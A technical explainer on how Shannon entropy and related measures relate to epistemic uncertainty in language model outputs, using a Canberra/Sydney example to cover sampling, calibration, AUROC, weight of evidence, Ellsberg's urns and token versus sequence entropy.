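# Entropy and Epistemic Uncertainty in Language Model Outputs

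## Background: a model's output probabilities and two kinds of uncertainty

A language model learns from a large body of text to assign probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Entropy, a quantity from information theory, measures how widely those probabilities are spread. It is low when one continuation has nearly all the probability and high when many continuations share it. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that comes from what the model has not learned, and more data or a better model could remove it. The two often rise together because a model that has not learned an answer tends to give several candidates similar probabilities, so developers and researchers often treat high entropy as a sign that an answer may be wrong. However, entropy can also be high because there are many good answers, and it can be low when the model gives nearly all the probability to a bad answer.

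Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?" The right answer is Canberra. Sydney, a much larger and better-known city, is a common wrong guess. Suppose that a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.9 and Sydney 0.1. (These are invented numbers, here and wherever the example returns.)

### From a prompt to a distribution over answers

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. Software cuts the prompt into tokens and turns each into a list of numbers, and a neural network processes these lists. Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, describe the final step: a function called the softmax converts the network's output into a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. If u_v is the raw score (the "logit") that the network computes for token v,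 then

p(v) = exp(u_v / T) / Σ_w exp(u_w / T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is a setting called the temperature. At T = 1 the formula leaves the model's own probabilities as they are. The result is the predictive distribution for the next token.

To produce a whole answer, the program selects one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, until it selects a token that marks the end. The probability of an answer s to a prompt x is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

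P(s | x) = P(s₁ | x) × P(s₂ | x, s₁) × P(s₃ | x, s₁, s₂) × …

If "Canberra" consists of two tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.92 and the second 0.98, the whole word has a probability of about 0.90.

Greedy selection takes the most probable token each time, so the model in the example would answer Canberra on every run and the text would never show its uncertainty. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so about one run in ten would answer Sydney. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) found that plain sampling from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produced incoherent text. The paper attributed this to the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together are drawn too often. It proposed nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities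 add up to at least a chosen threshold, rescales those probabilities and samples only from that set. Top-k sampling instead keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens.

These settings change the observed spread of answers. If Canberra and Sydney are single tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, raising the temperature to 2 changes the probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25, and lowering it to 0.5 changes them to roughly 0.99 and 0.01. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 removes Sydney, since Canberra reaches the threshold alone. None of this changes what the network has learned, so entropies from different studies are comparable only if the sampling settings are too. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled at temperature 1 with a nucleus threshold of 0.9 and a limit of 50 tokens, then drew one more answer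 at temperature 0.1 and graded it as the model's best attempt. They did not find their method particularly sensitive to such details.

### Shannon entropy

Claude Shannon introduced the entropy of a probability distribution in 1948, in his theory of communication. The starting point is the surprise of a single outcome, −log₂ p, which is 0 for a certain outcome and grows as the outcome becomes less probable. Entropy is the average surprise, with each outcome weighted by its own probability:

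H = −Σ p log₂ p.

With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. An outcome with probability zero adds nothing to the sum. For two possible answers the calculation runs as follows:

| Canberra | Sydney | Average surprise | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 × 0 | 0 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 | 0.47 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 | 1 bit |

A distribution over two outcomes has an entropy of at most 1 bit. With n outcomes, the maximum is log₂ n bits, reached when all are equally probable, so four equally likely cities would have an entropy of 2 bits. Many papers use natural logarithms and measure entropy in nats (1 bit is about 0.693 nats). Farquhar and colleagues define predictive entropy as the entropy of the output given the input.

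The entropy formula applies to any set of outcomes. For a language model, the outcomes can be possible next tokens, complete strings, or groups of answers that share a meaning. Entropy over these groups is called semantic entropy. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are different strings with the same meaning, so a model can have high entropy over strings but low entropy over meanings for the same question.

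### Chance and ignorance

A fair coin has a 0.5 probability of landing heads, and no amount of study will improve that forecast. This kind of uncertainty is called aleatoric, from *alea*, Latin for dice. A person who has forgotten the capital of Australia may also assign a probability of 0.5 to each of two cities, but this uncertainty is epistemic because an atlas would resolve it. Both distributions have an entropy of 1 bit. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) compare not knowing whether a coin will land on its head or tail with not knowing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail.

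The distinction is older than machine learning. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, trace the terms to two historical ideas of probability, stable frequency and degree of belief, and then to the study of risk, where analysts began to split total uncertainty into the two parts. For practical use in engineering, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller foresees none. They add that epistemic uncertainty can make separate events depend on one another. For instance, if nobody knows how strong a batch of steel is, every beam from that batch is uncertain for the same reason. Engineers still use both categories, as in Li, Valdebenito and colleagues' *Aleatory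 and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (2026).

Machine-learning researchers adopted the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" in the 2010s and tied them to parts of a learning system. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare three predictors: the ideal one, the best one that the chosen type of model can express, and the one that training produced. The gap between the first two causes what they call model uncertainty. The gap between the second and third causes approximation uncertainty, which depends on the quality and amount of the training data. Both kinds are epistemic. The uncertainty that would remain if both gaps were closed is aleatoric.

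This leaves open what information the ideal predictor has. Gruber and colleagues use the roll of a die to show why that matters. The result is pure chance to someone who knows only that the die is fair, but someone with exact measurements of its position and spin could in principle calculate it. Whether the uncertainty is aleatoric depends on the input, so the division makes sense only once the input is fixed. Aleatoric uncertainty is then what would remain for a perfect predictor with the same input. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* lists several competing definitions.

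Shorinwa and colleagues illustrate aleatoric uncertainty in language models with the prompt "What will the temperature be tomorrow?" They attribute the uncertainty entirely to the randomness of the weather. That seems too strong for weather in general, since a forecaster with today's pressure charts could narrow the range, but the prompt includes no charts or location. Their epistemic example is the seventh decimal digit of the square root of 2. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 6, but the correct digit is 5. (The expansion begins 1.41421356, so rounding to seven places would give a 6.) More training on the subject could remove the error. The wrong answer alone does not show whether the model's probabilities were spread over several digits or concentrated on 6. Entropy would have given a warning only if they were spread out.

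For a question with a discrete set of answers, Gruber and colleagues identify aleatoric uncertainty with a positive entropy of the *true* distribution of outcomes given the input. The entropy computed from a language model is that of the distribution the model has learned, which is guaranteed to match the true one only if the model is perfect. The true distribution for the capital of Australia puts everything on Canberra and has an entropy of 0 bits, so the 0.47 bits in the example do not come from chance in the world. However, training on text rewards the model for predicting what people write, and some people mistakenly name Sydney as the capital.

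### When does a spread of outputs show that the model does not know?

A model might answer "Canberra" half the time and "Sydney" half the time to two different prompts. If the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, the spread reflects something the model has not learned, but if the prompt is "Name a city in Australia", both answers are right. The entropy is 1 bit in either case. Open-ended text often resembles the city prompt. Holtzman and colleagues note that in some contexts the probabilities are flat across tens or hundreds of reasonable next words. Another model might answer "Sydney" to the capital question on every run, with an entropy of 0 bits, even though it has not learned the fact. The problem is to say what besides entropy would justify interpreting a spread as ignorance.

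Many researchers do read it that way for factual questions. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, for example, takes incompatible answers to one factual query to indicate that the model has no stable belief. Farquhar and colleagues build on the same idea to detect confabulations, which are wrong and arbitrary answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They propose that a system that detects a likely confabulation could decline to answer, warn the user, or look up relevant documents before answering.

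Others propose using the warning to bring in a person. Shorinwa and colleagues mention a robot that asks a human for guidance when its language model is uncertain, and further review of a model's output in legal work. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes semantic entropy as a safety gate that clinical workflows could readily use. That claim is stronger than the evidence behind it, because Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on question-answering datasets, one of them biomedical, and on short biographies, not on patient care.

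Hüllermeier and Waegeman report an argument, common among Bayesian statisticians, that the source of the uncertainty may not matter for these uses. Someone who must choose now between two answers, each with probability 0.5, can do no better by learning whether chance or ignorance produced those probabilities. The argument no longer holds once the system can wait or gather information, because looking up a document helps with a forgotten capital but not with a coin toss. Experiments in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which examples people should label next, support the distinction. Gruber and colleagues cite work by Nguyen and others from 2022 in which choosing examples with high epistemic uncertainty improved a model more than choosing at random or by entropy, while choosing examples with high aleatoric uncertainty did not help.

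### Calibration and AUROC

Studies mostly use two measures to test whether a warning sign works. The first is calibration. If a model is calibrated, outcomes to which it gives probability p occur in a fraction p of cases. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard illustration. Of 100 predictions that each have a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. If only 70 are, the model is overconfident by 0.10 at that level. To compute a common summary, the expected calibration error, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and average the gaps between each bin's mean confidence and its accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

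Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of their day were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some newer families are both highly accurate and well calibrated.

A confidence score can be well calibrated without helping a user find errors. Under a definition in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a constant prediction equal to the average outcome is perfectly calibrated. For example, a model that answers 70% of questions correctly and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a user decide which answers to check.

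The usual measure of how well an uncertainty score ranks wrong answers above right ones is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Suppose a model gives three right answers, with entropies of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 bits, and two wrong ones, with entropies of 0.4 and 0.9 bits. Of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, the wrong answer has the higher entropy in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

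AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. This makes it suitable for entropy, since an entropy in bits is not a probability of being right and cannot be calibrated as it stands. The constant confidence of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. If confidence is 0.99 on every right answer and 0.98 on every wrong one, the AUROC is 1, even though the confidence on the wrong answers is far too high.

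Most of these studies count an answer as wrong whatever the cause of the error. Farquhar and colleagues note that their tests include consistent errors learned from the training data as well as confabulations. Their method is not suited to catching the consistent errors, so they regard their scores as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations. A model that wrongly answers Sydney on every draw lowers the AUROC of an entropy score, because that answer ranks among the most certain.

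## What Shannon entropy measures, and what it leaves out about ignorance

If a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.9 and Sydney 0.1 as Australia's capital, the entropy of its answer distribution is 0.47 bits. Swapping the two probabilities leaves the entropy unchanged, although the model now favours the wrong city, because the formula uses only the probabilities and not the outcomes they belong to. This suited Shannon's purpose in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which was to work out how much a telegraph or telephone line must carry. He called the meaning of messages "irrelevant to the engineering problem". The system had to work for every message a sender might choose, whether true or false.

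### Shannon's conditions

Shannon asked for a measure of how uncertain we are about which of several events will occur, when we know their probabilities and nothing else. He required three properties of the measure, H. It should change continuously as the probabilities change. It should grow with n when all n events are equally likely. And if a choice takes place in two stages, H for the whole choice should equal H for the first stage plus H for the second, with the second weighted by the probability that it happens.

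His example of the last condition has three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The same result can come about in two steps. A fair coin selects the 1/2 outcome half the time, and otherwise there is a further choice between the remaining outcomes with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The condition demands that

H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = H(1/2, 1/2) + ½ H(2/3, 1/3),

and in bits the two sides agree, since 1.459 = 1 + ½ × 0.918. Shannon proved that only −K Σ p log p meets all three conditions. The constant K just sets the unit.

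Shannon wrote that this proof made his definition more plausible, but that the definition's real justification lay in its implications. The main one is that if a source produces symbols with an entropy of H bits each, nearly all the probability for long messages of N symbols falls on about 2^(NH) of them, each with a probability near 2^(−NH). Numbering those messages takes about NH binary digits, so transmitting them takes about H binary digits per symbol. Shannon estimated that English has a redundancy of roughly 50%, counting patterns over stretches of up to about eight letters. By his account, the structure of the language determines half of what we write and we choose the rest freely.

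This assumes that the probabilities are right. Shannon could take his probabilities from tables of letter and word frequencies, but a language model's probabilities are estimates learned in training. The formula −Σ p log p can be applied to any list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, so it doesn't distinguish a well-founded estimate from a guess.

### Perplexity, min-entropy and Rényi entropy

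Researchers often report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the entropy in bits. It converts an entropy into a number of equally likely options. A fair coin has a perplexity of 2, four equally likely cities have a perplexity of 4, and the 0.9/0.1 split has a perplexity of 1.38. Shannon's result about long messages supports this interpretation, because 2^(NH) messages of N symbols amount to 2^H options per symbol.

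"Perplexity" is also used for a model's score on a text, which is 2 raised to the average surprise of the tokens that actually occur. A model that makes confident but wrong predictions has a high perplexity on the text, even though each of its predicted distributions has a low perplexity.

Min-entropy looks only at the most probable outcome. It is −log₂ of the largest probability, so it ignores how the rest is shared out. Both min-entropy and Shannon entropy belong to a family named after the mathematician Alfréd Rényi:

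H_α = (1 / (1 − α)) log₂ Σ p^α.

In Rényi entropy, a larger α gives more weight to the more probable outcomes. At α = 0, the formula gives the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes, regardless of their probabilities. As α approaches 1, it becomes Shannon entropy. At α = 2, it is −log₂ of the chance that two independent draws agree, and as α goes to infinity, it becomes min-entropy.

Measuring uncertainty by entropy instead of by the probability of the top answer can reverse which of two models ranks as more uncertain. If one model splits its probability evenly between Canberra and Sydney, and another gives Canberra 0.6 and ten other cities 0.04 each, the second has higher entropy (about 2.3 bits versus 1 bit) even though it gives its top answer a higher probability.

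| Measure, in bits | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.6 and ten at 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Rényi entropy, α = 0 | 1 | 3.46 |
| Shannon entropy (α = 1) | 1 | 2.30 |
| Rényi entropy, α = 2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Min-entropy (α → ∞) | 1 | 0.74 |

The model with eleven candidate cities has much higher Shannon entropy than the model split evenly between two, but lower min-entropy. If both models are calibrated, the first model's top answer is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the second. Min-entropy is therefore the better warning for someone who will see only the top answer. But no entropy in this family depends on which city has which probability, so none of them can show that the top answer is wrong.

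### Expected surprise and actual surprise

Let p be the true distribution of outcomes for a given input and q the model's predictive distribution, so that H(q) is the entropy that researchers compute from the model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra average surprise from predicting with q when outcomes follow p:

KL(p||q) = Σ p log₂ (p / q).

It is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise.

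When outcomes follow p, the average surprise of a model that predicts with q is −Σ p log₂ q, its cross-entropy. Since log₂ q = log₂ p − log₂ (p / q), the cross-entropy splits into two parts:

−Σ p log₂ q = −Σ p log₂ p + Σ p log₂ (p / q) = H(p) + KL(p||q).

Training a language model to predict text reduces an estimate of the cross-entropy, H(p) + KL(p||q), where p is the distribution of the text and q is the model's distribution. Better learning can bring the KL divergence towards zero, but it cannot change H(p). The sum therefore separates aleatoric uncertainty, H(p), from KL(p||q), which measures what the model has failed to learn.

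H(q) is what the average surprise would be if the model's probabilities were right. It does not appear in the identity. The table compares H(q) with the other quantities, in bits, for two questions, one about the capital of Australia and one about the toss of a fair coin.

| Question and prediction | H(p) | H(q) | KL(p‖q) | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital: Canberra 0.9, Sydney 0.1 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
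| Capital: Canberra 0.5, Sydney 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Capital: Canberra 0.01, Sydney 0.99 | 0 | 0.08 | 6.64 | 6.64 |
| Fair coin: heads 0.5, tails 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fair coin: heads 0.9, tails 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 1.74 |

If a model puts probability 0.99 on Sydney and 0.01 on Canberra, the entropy is only 0.08 bits, but the surprise at the correct answer, Canberra, is −log₂ 0.01, or 6.64 bits. Language models do give some false answers with similar near-certainty. An even split has the same entropy for the coin and the capital, but it is the best possible prediction for the coin and one bit worse than the best for the capital. q alone does not determine the KL divergence, because the same q can be exactly right for one question and badly wrong for another.

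H(q) matches the average surprise if the model is calibrated. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with two possible answers each, and always gives one answer a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01. If the more probable answer is right 99 times, the average surprise is 0.08 bits, the same as the entropy. If it is right only 80 times, the average surprise rises to 1.34 bits, but the entropy is still 0.08. The correct answers are needed to tell these cases apart.

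### Two coins and the weight of evidence

Even a sensible probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Suppose someone has tossed a coin 10,000 times and seen 5,000 heads. She also has a coin she has never tossed, from a workshop that makes coins with every degree of bias, some towards heads and some towards tails. She gives heads a probability of 0.5 for each coin, so the next toss of either has an entropy of 1 bit, even though she knows a great deal about the first coin's bias and almost nothing about the second's.

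The difference appears when she gets more evidence. If she starts out considering every bias equally likely, then after h heads in n tosses, Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability of heads on the next toss as (h + 1) / (n + 2), as if she had started by imagining one head and one tail. Suppose she now tosses each coin three times and gets three heads. The probability of heads for the untested coin rises to 4/5 and its entropy drops to 0.72 bits, while the probability for the tested coin moves to 0.5001.

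Predictions about several tosses at once also differ, even before she makes them. For the tested coin, the four possible results of two tosses are practically equally likely, with an entropy of 2 bits. For the untested coin, two heads have a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and so do two tails, while each mixed result has 1/6. The entropy is 1.92 bits. Over ten tosses the figures are 10 bits for the tested coin and 8.4 for the untested one. The early tosses of the untested coin give information about its bias, which makes the later ones easier to predict. This fits one of Shannon's results, that the entropy of two events together equals the sum of their separate entropies only if they are independent. Oddly, the coin she knows less about has the lower entropy. (Comparing the predictions that follow from each possible bias also separates the coins, since the predictions agree for the tested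 coin and conflict for the untested one.)

Entropy leaves out the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability, whichever way that evidence points. The economist John Maynard Keynes discussed this quantity in 1921 and called it the weight of an argument. Peden (2018) keeps Keynes's phrase because the other common term, "weight of evidence", can also mean how strongly the evidence confirms a hypothesis or, in law, which side the evidence favours.

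For Keynes, new relevant evidence may raise a probability, lower it or leave it where it was, but it always adds weight. The 10,000 tosses added a lot of weight and left the probability at 0.5. He did not think that a probability with more weight is more likely to be right. Given what the person knows, 0.5 is the correct figure for both coins. He also did not think that weights can always be compared, though they clearly can be when one body of evidence contains all of the other and something more.

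Learning can even raise entropy. Suppose another coin from the workshop lands heads on its first eight tosses. The rule of succession gives heads a probability of 9/10, with an entropy of 0.47 bits. A further 1,000 tosses bring the totals to 504 heads and 504 tails. The person now knows far more about the coin, but the probability of heads has fallen to 0.5 and the entropy has risen to 1 bit. If the coin is fair, the KL divergence has dropped from 0.74 bits to zero.

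This is consistent with Shannon's proof that knowing one thing never increases the uncertainty about another, because his result is about an average over everything one might learn. Suppose someone gives Canberra a probability of 0.9 and is about to ask a friend. The reply has a 0.8 chance of making her certain of Canberra and a 0.2 chance of lowering her probability to 0.5. Her average entropy afterwards will be 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 bits, which is below her current 0.47, even though the second reply would raise it to 1 bit. Likewise, a rise in a model's entropy on some question after further training does not prove that the model has become worse informed.

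### Ellsberg's urns and sets of probabilities

Many people treat the two kinds of 0.5 differently. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes choices in which reasonable people violate the statistician Leonard Savage's rules of rational choice. Under those rules, a person should choose as if she assigned one probability to each event and maximised her expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of how much she values each outcome.

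In one of Ellsberg's examples, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. A bet on a colour pays $100 if a ball of that colour is drawn. Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred to draw from the known urn, both when betting on red and when betting on black. If these choices reflect probabilities, red and black must each have a probability below 0.5 in the unknown urn. But the two probabilities must add up to 1, so no probabilities fit the choices, and without probabilities the unknown urn's entropy can't be computed.

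Ellsberg put these questions to colleagues and seminar audiences as hypothetical choices, and let them reconsider after he pointed out the conflict. Some followed the axioms. Others, including Savage himself, broke them and stood by their choices. A minority preferred the unknown urn. The sample was not representative, but Ellsberg wanted to know whether careful people would stand by choices that broke the axioms after reflection, not how common those choices were. Some did, though this doesn't settle whether they were right to.

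He also proposed a rule that produces the majority's choices. It values a bet at a weighted average of two expected payoffs, one under the person's best estimate of the probabilities and the other under the worst distribution they consider possible. The more they trust their estimate, the more weight the first payoff gets. For the known urn, both payoffs are $50. For the unknown urn, the first is $50 but the second is $0, so someone who gives the first a weight of 0.6 values a bet on either colour at $30.

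The rule needs a set of distributions rather than a single one. Theories of imprecise probability use such sets as the basic description of belief. A simple version changes the rule of succession. The person still imagines two tosses before the real ones, but instead of assuming one head and one tail, allows the imaginary heads to be any amount from 0 to 2. After h heads in n tosses, the probability of heads then lies between h / (n + 2) and (h + 2) / (n + 2). Before any tosses, that is the whole range from 0 to 1. After five heads in ten tosses it is 0.417 to 0.583, and after 5,000 heads in 10,000 it is 0.4999 to 0.5001. The width of the range, 2 / (n + 2), depends only on the number of tosses, so it behaves like a measure of weight. Entropy also becomes a range, which runs from 0 to 1 bit before any tosses and is practically 1 bit after the 10,000.

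Peden discusses objections to measuring weight with imprecise probabilities, and applies the measure to a paradox of the philosopher Karl Popper, who was troubled that a long run of ideal evidence could leave a probability unchanged. One difficulty is that the evidence in the coin example gives no reason to use two imaginary tosses. With 200 of them, the range after five heads in ten tosses would still run from 0.02 to 0.98, and with no limit on their number, it would never narrow.

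Using a range of probabilities can also lead someone to refuse a certain profit. Suppose the probability of heads ranges from 0.417 to 0.583, and a bet on heads and a bet on tails each cost $45 and pay $100 if they win. A cautious person who buys a bet only if it is worth the price at every probability in the range will refuse both, because each might be worth as little as $41.70. Yet together they cost $90 and are certain to pay $100. A defender can answer that she would buy the two bets if they were offered as a pair, but then her choices depend on how the offers arrive.

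### Is a single probability enough?

Bayesians who use precise probabilities see no need for sets. In the coin example the person already has a distribution over the possible biases, and the weight of her evidence shows in how narrow that distribution is. For a single bet she can ignore it. If P(θ) is the probability that the coin's chance of heads is θ, then

P(heads) = Σ P(θ) × θ,

with an integral in place of the sum if the bias can take any value. A $100 bet on heads is worth 100 × P(heads), which is $50 for both coins. The spread of P(θ) has dropped out of the calculation. By this reasoning, someone who pays extra for the known urn is paying for a difference that does not affect what she can expect to win.

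In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed a rule for choosing probabilities. Among all the distributions that fit what we know, we should use the one with the highest entropy, because choosing any other would assume information we do not have. If we know only that a die has six faces, the rule gives each face a probability of 1/6, with an entropy of 2.58 bits. If we also know that its long-run average is 4.5, rather than the 3.5 of a fair die, the rule gives the faces from one to six probabilities of about 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.17, 0.24 and 0.35, and the entropy falls to 2.33 bits. On this view, a flat distribution correctly represents ignorance, and 1 bit is the right entropy for a coin that nobody has tossed.

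The flat distribution also has the smallest worst-case surprise, which is an argument for it that does not depend on Jaynes's idea of missing information. A forecaster who gives each of n answers a probability of 1/n has a surprise of log₂ n bits whichever answer is true. Any other forecast gives at least one answer a probability below 1/n, and if that answer is true, the surprise is larger than log₂ n bits.

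The single-bet argument applies only when the person must choose immediately. Suppose instead that she can see one toss before choosing which side to bet on. With the tested coin, seeing the toss is worth almost nothing, and the bet is still worth $50. With the untested coin, the side that came up has a 2/3 probability of coming up again, so the bet is now worth $66.67. Seeing three tosses raises its value to $70, and no number of tosses can raise it above $75. Both coins have an entropy of 1 bit before she sees any tosses, so she can't use entropy to decide whether seeing one is worth paying for.

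Keynes was unsure how much weight mattered in practice, partly because he saw no principle for deciding when to stop collecting evidence. The coin example suggests one. If each toss costs $5, the person should pay for one toss and then stop, because two more would cost $10 and no amount of further evidence could add more than $8.33. This ordinary Bayesian calculation uses the distribution over biases, which cannot be recovered from the probability of 0.5 or its entropy. So people who favour precise probabilities and people who favour sets of probabilities can agree that the entropy of one toss omits the weight of evidence. They disagree about whether a distribution over biases is an honest way to represent that weight when there is no evidence about the biases.

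Whether a distribution is flat depends on how one divides the options. Someone who has no idea which city is Australia's capital might divide the answers into "Canberra" and "some other city", which gives Canberra a probability of 0.5 and an entropy of 1 bit. Or she might list Canberra along with the capitals of the six states and the Northern Territory, which gives Canberra a probability of 1/8 and an entropy of 3 bits. She knows the same amount about which city is the capital in both cases.

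This problem is more serious for the untested coin, because the choice of flat distribution determines whether she can learn anything from the tosses. If she applies the maximum-entropy rule to whole sequences of ten tosses, she gives each of the 1,024 sequences the same probability. The entropy is 10 bits, and the distribution is exactly the one for a coin known to be fair, so the probability of a tenth head is still 0.5 after nine heads in a row. If she starts with a flat distribution over biases instead, the probability of a tenth head is 10/11.

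Franklin, in *Resurrecting Logical Probability*, defends the view that some probabilities are matters of logic, degrees to which evidence partly implies a conclusion. To the charge that fixing initial probabilities by symmetry must lead to paradoxes like these, he replies in part that initial probabilities are imprecise or carry little weight, so disagreement about them does not matter within limits. This is convincing when both sides can learn, since enough tosses will bring most starting points together, but it does not help with the flat distribution over sequences, which no number of tosses will shift. He also replies that logic can tell reasonable initial probabilities from unreasonable ones, and that real disagreements usually come from differences in background information. Logic might well rule out a starting point that makes learning impossible, but the reason for rejecting it would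 have nothing to do with its entropy, which is the maximum possible.

A language model's options are the tokens in its vocabulary, which its designers did not choose to represent ignorance about cities. A uniform distribution over 50,000 tokens has an entropy of 15.6 bits, but it would not give Canberra and Sydney equal probability if more tokens could begin one name than the other.

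## From token entropy to belief in a proposition

A language model assigns probabilities to strings of tokens, and many different strings can express the same proposition, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Calculating a probability for the proposition from the probabilities of the strings takes several steps, and the choices made in those steps change the entropy.

### Token entropy and sequence entropy

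Token entropy is the Shannon entropy of the distribution over the next token at one position:

H_t = −Σ_v p(v | x, s_<t) log₂ p(v | x, s_<t),

where x is the prompt, s_<t is the answer so far, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Some services return only the most probable tokens, so researchers often rescale those probabilities to add up to 1 and use them alone, which can only lower the result.

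Sequence entropy is the entropy of the distribution over whole output strings. Suppose a model is asked for Australia's capital. Half the time it begins its reply with "It's", and half the time it begins with the city's name. In both cases it names Canberra with probability 0.9 and Sydney with probability 0.1, then stops, so there are four possible strings.

| String | Probability | Surprise in bits |
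|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.45 | 1.15 |
| It's Canberra | 0.45 | 1.15 |
| Sydney | 0.05 | 4.32 |
| It's Sydney | 0.05 | 4.32 |

The average surprise, and so the sequence entropy, is 1.469 bits. Shannon's condition for choices made in stages gives the same total one token at a time, by what is called the chain rule:

H(S | x) = H(S₁ | x) + H(S₂ | x, S₁) + H(S₃ | x, S₁, S₂) + …

Each term after the first is an average over the beginnings the model might have written. The first token is "It's", "Canberra" or "Sydney", with an entropy of 1.2345 bits. The second has an entropy of 0.469 bits after "It's" and zero after a city. The model begins with "It's" half the time, so the second token adds half of 0.469, or 0.2345 bits. Of the total of 1.469 bits, exactly 1 bit comes from the choice of wording, and the other 0.469 bits come from the choice of city, the only part that concerns the answer about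 Australia.

Real models can produce far too many strings to list, so researchers draw M sample answers and average their surprises:

H(S | x) ≈ −(1/M) Σ_m log₂ P(s⁽ᵐ⁾ | x).

This is right on average but can be inaccurate with few samples. In the example, ten samples include no Sydney about 35% of the time, and the estimate is then 1.15 bits. Another method adds up the token entropies along each sampled answer and averages the totals. The total is 1.23 bits for "Canberra" and 1.70 for "It's Canberra", so the estimate always lies between those figures. It accounts for Sydney even if no sample mentions it, because each token entropy is calculated from all the candidate tokens, not just the one sampled.

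For the same reason, token entropy does not depend on which candidate the model samples. The answers "Canberra" and "Sydney" have identical token entropies, 1.23 bits and then zero, although the surprise of "Sydney" is much greater.

### Length and the decisive token

Longer answers involve more choices, so their sequence entropy tends to be higher. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, mention a sequence of 50 words that each have a probability of 0.8. The whole sequence has a surprise of 16.1 bits, whereas one such word has only 0.32. In 2020 Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales, who worked on machine translation and speech recognition, used a length-normalised version that divides the surprise by the number of tokens L:

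−(1/L) log₂ P(s | x).

If each word is one token, this gives 0.32 bits for both the single word and the 50-word sequence. Many researchers use a similar score, mean token entropy, which averages H_t over the positions in an answer.

Averaging removes the effect of length, but it also hides which tokens are uncertain. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse et al., 2026) shows an answer containing nine claims, of which only one, a price of $1,699, is wrong. If a model has written "$1," and gives both "699" and "499" a high probability, the candidates are two incompatible prices. If it has written "$1,699 with" and splits its probability between "an" and "the", only the phrasing is uncertain. If the price token in a 20-token sentence has an entropy of 1 bit and the other 19 tokens have 0.02 bits each, the mean is 0.069 bits. A sentence with 0.1 bits of harmless variation at every token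 has a higher mean, so it would look less reliable.

Dentan and colleagues try to correct this by checking whether the candidates at each position contradict one another. They treat two tokens as contradictory if the same words tend to appear beside them in Wikipedia, because such tokens can replace each other in a sentence. Their score is high only if the model spreads its probability over several candidates and they contradict each other. They tested it on 16 models in four European languages. At strict cutoffs, which caught at most a fifth of the false claims, 78% of the flagged claims were false on average, compared with 69% for an older method called claim-conditioned probability. The older method was slightly better over the full range of cutoffs, but much slower. Like plain token entropy, the new score is low when the model gives nearly all the probability to a wrong price.

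### Several wordings of one answer

Different wordings of the same answer also split its probability. Suppose a model gives "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" a probability of 0.2 each, and "Sydney" 0.4. Sydney is the most probable string, yet the model names Canberra 60% of the time. The entropy is 1.92 bits over strings but 0.97 bits over cities.

Ari Holtzman and others described this problem in 2021 and called it surface form competition. In multiple-choice tests that score a model by the probability it gives each listed option, "computer" can lose because the model gives part of its probability to "PC", which means the same thing but is not on the list. They corrected for this by dividing each option's probability after the question by its probability after a generic lead-in, which removed the advantage of common wordings.

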